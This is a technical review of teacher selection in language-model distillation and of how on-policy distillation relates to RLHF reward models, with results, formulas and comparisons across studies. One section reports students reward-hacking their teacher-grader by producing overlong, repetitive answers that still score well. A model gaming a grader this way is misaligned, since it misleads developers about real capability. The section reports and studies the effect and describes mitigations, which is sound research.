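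| Measure | Spearman correlation | Accuracy missed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own accuracy | 0.11 | 7.7 |
| Student's loss on the answers | 0.44 | 5.4 |
| GRACE | 0.86 | 0.3 |

Llama 70B was the most accurate teacher, but a different teacher produced the best student. At a fixed temperature of 0.6, for instance, the best teacher was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The Llama student learned more from a Qwen teacher than from any Llama teacher, so compatibility depends on more than model family.

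GRACE's correlation was 0.74 with an OLMo student, and again above 0.85 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on the harder MATH dataset. But on MATH, the student trained by the teacher GRACE chose scored 3.9 points below the best student, while the student trained by the most accurate teacher scored 5.9 points below it, so the practical gain was much smaller. The 120 combinations of teacher and temperature are also weaker evidence than 120 separate teachers would be.

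GRACE has known weaknesses. If a teacher repeats itself many times before giving its answer, the repetition is easy to predict and the gradients shrink, so the score can be excellent even though the student learns nothing useful. In a small test on ARC, a set of science questions, some teachers with very bad scores still trained strong students. Even when the score predicts the result well, it doesn't identify the cause. The Gemma teachers gave accurate but extremely concise answers, and their students turned out weaker. The students may have had trouble because the style was unfamiliar or because the answers skipped steps they needed, and a gradient score can't distinguish between these explanations.

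More recent scores are meant to make teachers easier to compare. Yang and colleagues, who compared 11 reasoning teachers, use a Rank-Surprisal Ratio based on how highly the student ranks the teacher's tokens and how improbable they are under the student. Choosing teachers by this ratio, with only 200 solutions from each, led to student results close to the best available. Another score, Local Naturalness, measures how probable each short reasoning step is under the student, given only the text just before it.

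*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) chooses a teacher without generating full solutions. It picks the teacher whose solutions have the lowest average loss on their first tokens, as measured with the pretrained student. This works even though the loss on whole answers predicted poorly in the GSM8K experiment. One possible reason is that later tokens are often easy to guess from the earlier text, so a long answer can have a low average loss even if its approach is unfamiliar to the student. Nobody has yet compared all these scores on the same large set of teachers.

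### Which remedies fit which labels?

The right remedy depends on the cause, and also on whether the student learns from token probabilities or from written answers.

| Possible cause | Token probabilities | Written answers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Strong evidence in image classifiers | Likely if the teacher always writes its most likely token | Soften the probabilities, or sample answers |
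| Lost signals | Strong evidence in puzzles and small language models | Little direct evidence | Train on earlier versions of the teacher |
| Limited capacity | Strong evidence in pretraining | Depends on the task | Use a medium-sized teacher, or several in order of strength |
| Poor compatibility | The scores above don't test it | Good evidence in mathematics | Compare a small sample of answers from each teacher |

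Earlier versions are useful only if the developer picks the right ones. In the parity puzzle, a version from half a million steps too early or too late didn't work. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between how well the teacher generalizes and how far it is ahead of the student. The best choice can also change as the student improves, so progressive distillation moves the student from simpler to stronger teachers. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existing schedules usually ignore the difficulty of individual examples. A schedule could save the hardest problems for the stronger teachers. Developers who use somebody else's model usually can't follow this approach exactly, because companies often release only the finished version.

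A medium-sized teacher is easier to find, and it is a sensible choice when the student is small and the labels are token probabilities. But the losses in the table for the 198-million-parameter student suggest that developers should worry more about choosing a teacher that is too weak than one that is too strong. When the labels are written answers, size is a poor guide, so it makes more sense to compare the answers themselves.

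Mixing the teacher's labels with ordinary text mainly protects against weak teachers. Lu and Liu usually got the best results by giving the teacher's labels a weight of only 0.2 for the weakest teachers and 0.6 to 0.8 for the strongest. Even the best weights didn't remove the reversal among their strongest teachers. Busbridge and colleagues found that the student's loss hardly changed for weights above one half, and that lower weights helped only with particularly weak teachers. If the teacher is too strong, mixing in easier answers seems more promising, as it was for Li and colleagues' small students.

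Busbridge and colleagues found that, given enough text, training a student without a teacher matches or beats distillation, and that larger students need more computing power to reach that point. They recommend spending the whole budget on the student if a developer needs only one student and would have to train the teacher first.

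## Are the two findings the same phenomenon?

The two findings are related but not the same. Developers measure a reward model's accuracy and a teacher's benchmark score without involving the student, so neither number measures how much a particular student can learn. But the usual failures differ, because a reward model with low reward variance mainly slows learning, while an unsuitable source of written answers can leave the student worse off at the end of training. The findings are most alike in on-policy distillation, which is mathematically a form of RLHF. A strong teacher there can fail in much the same ways as a reward model.

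### Are strong teachers inherently weak supervisors?

Razin and colleagues compare the two findings in a short remark and call them similar but distinct. They write that strong models "inherently provide weak supervision" in the progressive distillation experiments of Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues. In RLHF, by contrast, properties other than accuracy determine whether a reward model is a good teacher, and high accuracy doesn't make it a poor one.

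The distinction holds for the parity puzzle, where all perfect teachers give the same labels, which are hard to learn from. Perfectly accurate reward models can give very different scores, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

It doesn't hold for distillation in general. Menon and colleagues built teachers that made the same top choices with different probabilities, and the teacher with the true probabilities trained the best student. That result looks much more like the reward model finding, because the student's results changed with the teacher's probabilities even though the teacher's accuracy stayed fixed. Being stronger didn't make a teacher worse in that work, and many of the strongest teachers that write answers also did well.

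A perfect signal can also cause problems in RLHF. In the example with five answers, training on the exact true rewards left the policy stuck on a mediocre answer for a very long time. Perfect accuracy alone does not cause this delay. A reward model that scored the mediocre answer −0.99, just above the −1 of the poor answers, would avoid it and still rank every pair correctly.

### Slow learning or a worse result?

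A reward model grades answers that the student wrote, while a label source usually supplies its own. These answers can show the student a solution it would never have found. They can also train it to imitate text that it can't produce well, and more training on such text doesn't necessarily help. By contrast, if a reward model's scores are close together but in the right order, a policy trained without a KL penalty can still learn to produce better answers eventually.

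There are exceptions on both sides. In the parity puzzle, the student could eventually learn from the final teacher's labels alone, but it would need an impractical number of examples. The student learns slowly because the signal is correct but uninformative, so this case is closer to the low-variance problem than Razin and colleagues suggest. Song and Zheng note that, in pretraining distillation, a larger training budget for the student changes which teacher is best. Part of the capacity gap may therefore come from too little training. In RLHF, a KL penalty can turn slow learning into a worse result, as it did for the perfectly accurate reward model in the example with four answers.

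### On-policy distillation as RLHF

On-policy distillation usually minimizes the KL divergence from the student $\pi_\theta$ to the teacher $\pi_T$. Writing out the definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_T(y|x)\big] = -\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_T(y|x)\big] + H(\pi_\theta)\Big),$$

where $H(\pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]$ is the student's entropy, which is high when it spreads its probability over many answers. Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as maximizing a reward, the teacher's log-probability, plus an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the best policy would always give the one answer that the teacher finds most probable.

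Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, turn this into the usual RLHF objective by adding and subtracting the log-probability under a reference model:

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reward is now the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the reference model's, and the KL penalty has a weight of $\lambda = 1$. Any reference model works, because its terms in the reward and the penalty cancel.

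The fixed weight makes the teacher the end point of training, because the divergence is zero only when the student matches the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that distilling directly from a weaker teacher limits a stronger student to a lower level. A reward model doesn't impose this limit, since a small model that writes badly can still grade a larger one's answers.

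Yang and colleagues loosen the limit by multiplying the reward by 1.25, which sets the student's training target beyond the teacher. In one experiment, the teacher was a copy of the student further trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and it averaged 46.0 on four competition tests. The student reached 46.5 with ordinary on-policy distillation and 48.0 with the larger reward. A factor of 1.5 could make training unstable, possibly because the student exploited errors in the log-ratio.

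The equivalence is exact for the objective but not for the usual training step, which rewards each token only for its own log-ratio and ignores the token's effect on the rest of the answer. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the matching result for single tokens, with the preceding text held fixed.

### Does the reward variance argument carry over?

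The basic argument does. At any point in training, the quantity that acts as the reward is

$$\ell(y) = \log\pi_T(y|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y|x),$$

which takes the place of the score in the formula for a tabular policy's logit changes. If $\ell$ is nearly the same for every answer the student is likely to give, the student barely changes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, prove a bound for the choice of a single token $a$ in a given context:

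$$\|g\|^2 \;\leq\; \mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell(a)]\cdot \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\|^2\big],$$

where $g$ is the average update direction.

Low variance means something different here, though. If $\ell$ is constant over everything the student writes, the student and teacher agree on the relative probabilities of those answers. Either the student already matches the teacher, or the teacher differs only in giving answers that the student almost never writes. In the second case, the student would learn almost nothing by this method even from a much better teacher, although the teacher's own written answers could be very useful.

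A squeezed reward also has a counterpart. Suppose the teacher came from the student through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so that

$$\pi_T(a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta A(a)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the initial student, $A$ is the reward rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and $\eta$ measures how far the teacher has moved. Wang, Zhou and colleagues show that the student's first update is then exactly $\eta$ times the reinforcement learning update. A small $\eta$ shrinks the update just as a squeeze would, but it also brings the teacher closer to the student in proportion. The student doesn't take longer to catch up. It has less to gain. For the models in their experiments, they estimate $\eta$ at between 0.20 and 0.77, and the measured gradients were about 60% as large as in reinforcement learning.

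Theorem 1 from Razin and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that rewards stay within a fixed range, and the log-ratio has no lower limit. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) explains that when the student writes text to which the teacher assigns almost no probability, the log-ratio can become so large in magnitude that the estimated updates are extremely noisy. This is especially likely when the two models come from different families.

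*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares this noise with the noise from training on the teacher's sampled answers. When student and teacher are identical, the on-policy update is zero for every sample, while training on the teacher's answers still produces random updates. When the two models are far apart, the on-policy noise can be larger by any factor. A strong teacher that is very unlike its student may therefore hinder training through noisy updates, even when its scores vary widely.

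### How a better teacher can give worse grades

A teacher can also solve problems well but grade the student's attempts badly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out that a teacher's higher average reward doesn't guarantee that its log-ratios favor the student's better answers. Suppose a student solves a problem by geometry 30% of the time and is otherwise almost always wrong. The teacher solves it 91% of the time, nearly always by algebra.

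| Answer | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log-ratio | Logit change, on-policy | Logit change, teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by geometry | 0.300 | 0.01 | −3.40 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Wrong | 0.699 | 0.09 | −2.05 | +0.28 | −0.61 |
| Correct, by algebra | 0.001 | 0.90 | 6.80 | +0.01 | +0.90 |

(Logit changes are for a tabular policy, per unit of time at the start of training. The last column is for a student that learns from the teacher's own answers.)

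The teacher gives the geometric solution an even lower probability than the wrong answer, so on-policy distillation initially makes the student wrong more often. With exact gradients, the student would recover and eventually match the teacher. In real training, the student would rarely write the algebraic solution, so it would rarely learn that the teacher gives that solution a higher probability. Training on the teacher's answers avoids this problem, at least if the student can reproduce them.

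In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a teacher that seems to behave this way. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, and a version of each trained further with GRPO. The 4B GRPO model was the strongest but the worst teacher, and its student stayed near 2% on the AIME 2025 competition. The best student came from the 1.7B GRPO model.

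To explain this, they measured the average log-ratio per token for the student's correct answers minus the average for its wrong ones. The difference stayed negative for the 4B GRPO teacher, so this teacher tended to favor wrong answers. For the 1.7B GRPO teacher, it started negative and later became positive. With only four teachers, this evidence is suggestive at best. The measure also uses answers from the student as it trains, so it may partly reflect how well each run was already going.

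### When a correct ranking isn't enough

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, report a failure that looks more like the one in RLHF. They trained a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-1.5B, separately with two teachers. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after reinforcement learning. The other, R1-Distill-7B, was larger and slightly better at mathematics. Training with JustRL closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, but training with the 7B model did not improve the student.

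Both teachers were about equally good at distinguishing the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, JustRL gave the correct answer a higher average log-ratio 73% of the time, and the 7B model did so 75% of the time. This is a measure of pairwise accuracy, and it did not predict which teacher would work.

The 7B teacher produced persistently smaller gradients, as a reward model with low variance would. But late in training, its scores for individual tokens were larger than JustRL's. Li, Zuo and colleagues suspect that these token scores pull in different directions and partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the landscape is flat for a different reason than in Razin and colleagues' theorem.

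Another experiment suggests that the 7B model had little new to teach. Li, Zuo and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the student and R1-Distill-1.5B, its own earlier version, as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student had at the start. The two teachers apparently give similar feedback on text that the student writes. The 7B result is also a clear case of a stronger teacher leading to a worse final result, not just slower learning.

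Reinforcement learning on the teacher can help or hurt the student. Li, Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got better results from a 4B teacher trained with GRPO than from the ordinary Qwen3-4B, the opposite of what Wang, Wang and colleagues found. The likely reason is that Li, Zuo and colleagues started GRPO from the pretrained 4B model, which resembled the pretrained student, while the other team started from models that were already post-trained. The GRPO-trained 4B teacher also shared more of its likely next tokens with the student from the start.

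### Reward hacking by the student

If a teacher acts as a reward model, students should be able to exploit its errors, and Cui and colleagues found that they can. When Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the student's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

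The teacher rarely wrote overlong, repetitive answers itself, yet even before training it gave some of its highest scores to the student's. Writing good answers is evidently a different skill from grading poor ones. Excluding from training any answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. In separate experiments, both Cui and colleagues and Li, Zuo and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the student on written answers. This moves the student toward text the teacher can judge more reliably.

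Cui and colleagues also tested whether successful on-policy distillation teaches the student anything new. With JustRL as the teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. They then drew 256 answers per problem from each model, drew more from the initial student where needed, and checked the doubtful cases by hand. They found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The initial student solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained student solved 65. Distillation made correct answers more common without letting the student solve new problems, as one would expect from training that only scores the student's own attempts. The experiment used small models and two teachers derived from the student, so a teacher with different knowledge might teach the student something new.

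### How often does a stronger teacher help?

These failures don't mean developers should avoid strong teachers for on-policy distillation. Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which averaged 59.7 on four math competitions, to teach two much smaller students.

| Student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's answers | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 |
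| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 |

The gains are large, but they don't show that the strongest teacher is best, because there was no weaker teacher for comparison. Direct comparisons have mixed results. In *When History Lies* (2026), a study of tool use, replacing a 1.7B teacher with an 8B one raised a 1.7B student's main score from 0.870 to 0.919. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) found that 4B and 14B teachers were almost equally good for a 1.7B student. *SOD* (2026), which trained small models as agents, found that a 0.6B student did noticeably worse with a 14B teacher than with a 4B one.

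That last result depended on the training method. When the SOD researchers reweighted the teacher's signal at each step to reduce the influence of unreliable guidance, the 14B teacher became the better one. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) instead combines the teacher's signal with an automatic check of the answers. With an 8B teacher and a 0.6B student, this method scored 29.2 points higher on logic puzzles than ordinary on-policy distillation. The check identifies which of the student's answers are correct, information that a poor grader lacks.

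*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the best teacher depends on the student's size. It ranked teachers by how well their gradients pointed toward success. For a 0.6B student, the best teacher was generally the student itself when shown a correct solution. For a 1.7B student answering yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-8B was better.

Students can also do well on familiar problems while getting worse on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to teach Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems. On the easier tests, the students reached 99.3% of the teacher's score. On harder competition problems, they scored 3.7% below their starting point, although the teacher was better than the initial student on most tests. Improving both the teacher and the range of training problems removed the loss, so the teacher's strength was only part of the cause.

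### Language models as preference labelers

AI feedback replaces human labelers with a language model that chooses the better of two answers. This model judges answers, as a reward model does, but its choices become fixed training data, as a teacher's answers do in distillation. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, or train the language model on them directly with DPO.

A labeler that only picks the better of two answers can't cause low reward variance by scoring them too similarly, because its labels don't record how strongly it preferred one. A reward model trained on those labels can still have low reward variance. If a labeler picks the better answer with probability $a$ and its errors are random, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is $\log(a/(1-a))$. That gap is 0.4 for a labeler that is right 60% of the time, 1.1 at 75% and 2.9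 at 95%. A more reliable labeler would then improve the order of the scores and widen the gaps between them. This doesn't hold for consistent biases. A labeler that always prefers longer answers can lead the reward model to score a longer answer much higher even when it isn't better.

There is much less evidence about the strength of labelers than about the strength of teachers that write answers. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) argues for using weak models as labelers. This is plausible when judging an answer is easier than writing one. A labeler that is weak at writing also doesn't pull the student toward its own style as directly as a weak answer writer does.

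The story-writing study by Raychev and colleagues is the closest comparison of labelers. Larger direct judges trained better policies, but the more accurate reasoning judges usually trained worse ones. A stronger labeler therefore seems a reasonable default, though it may not train a better policy.
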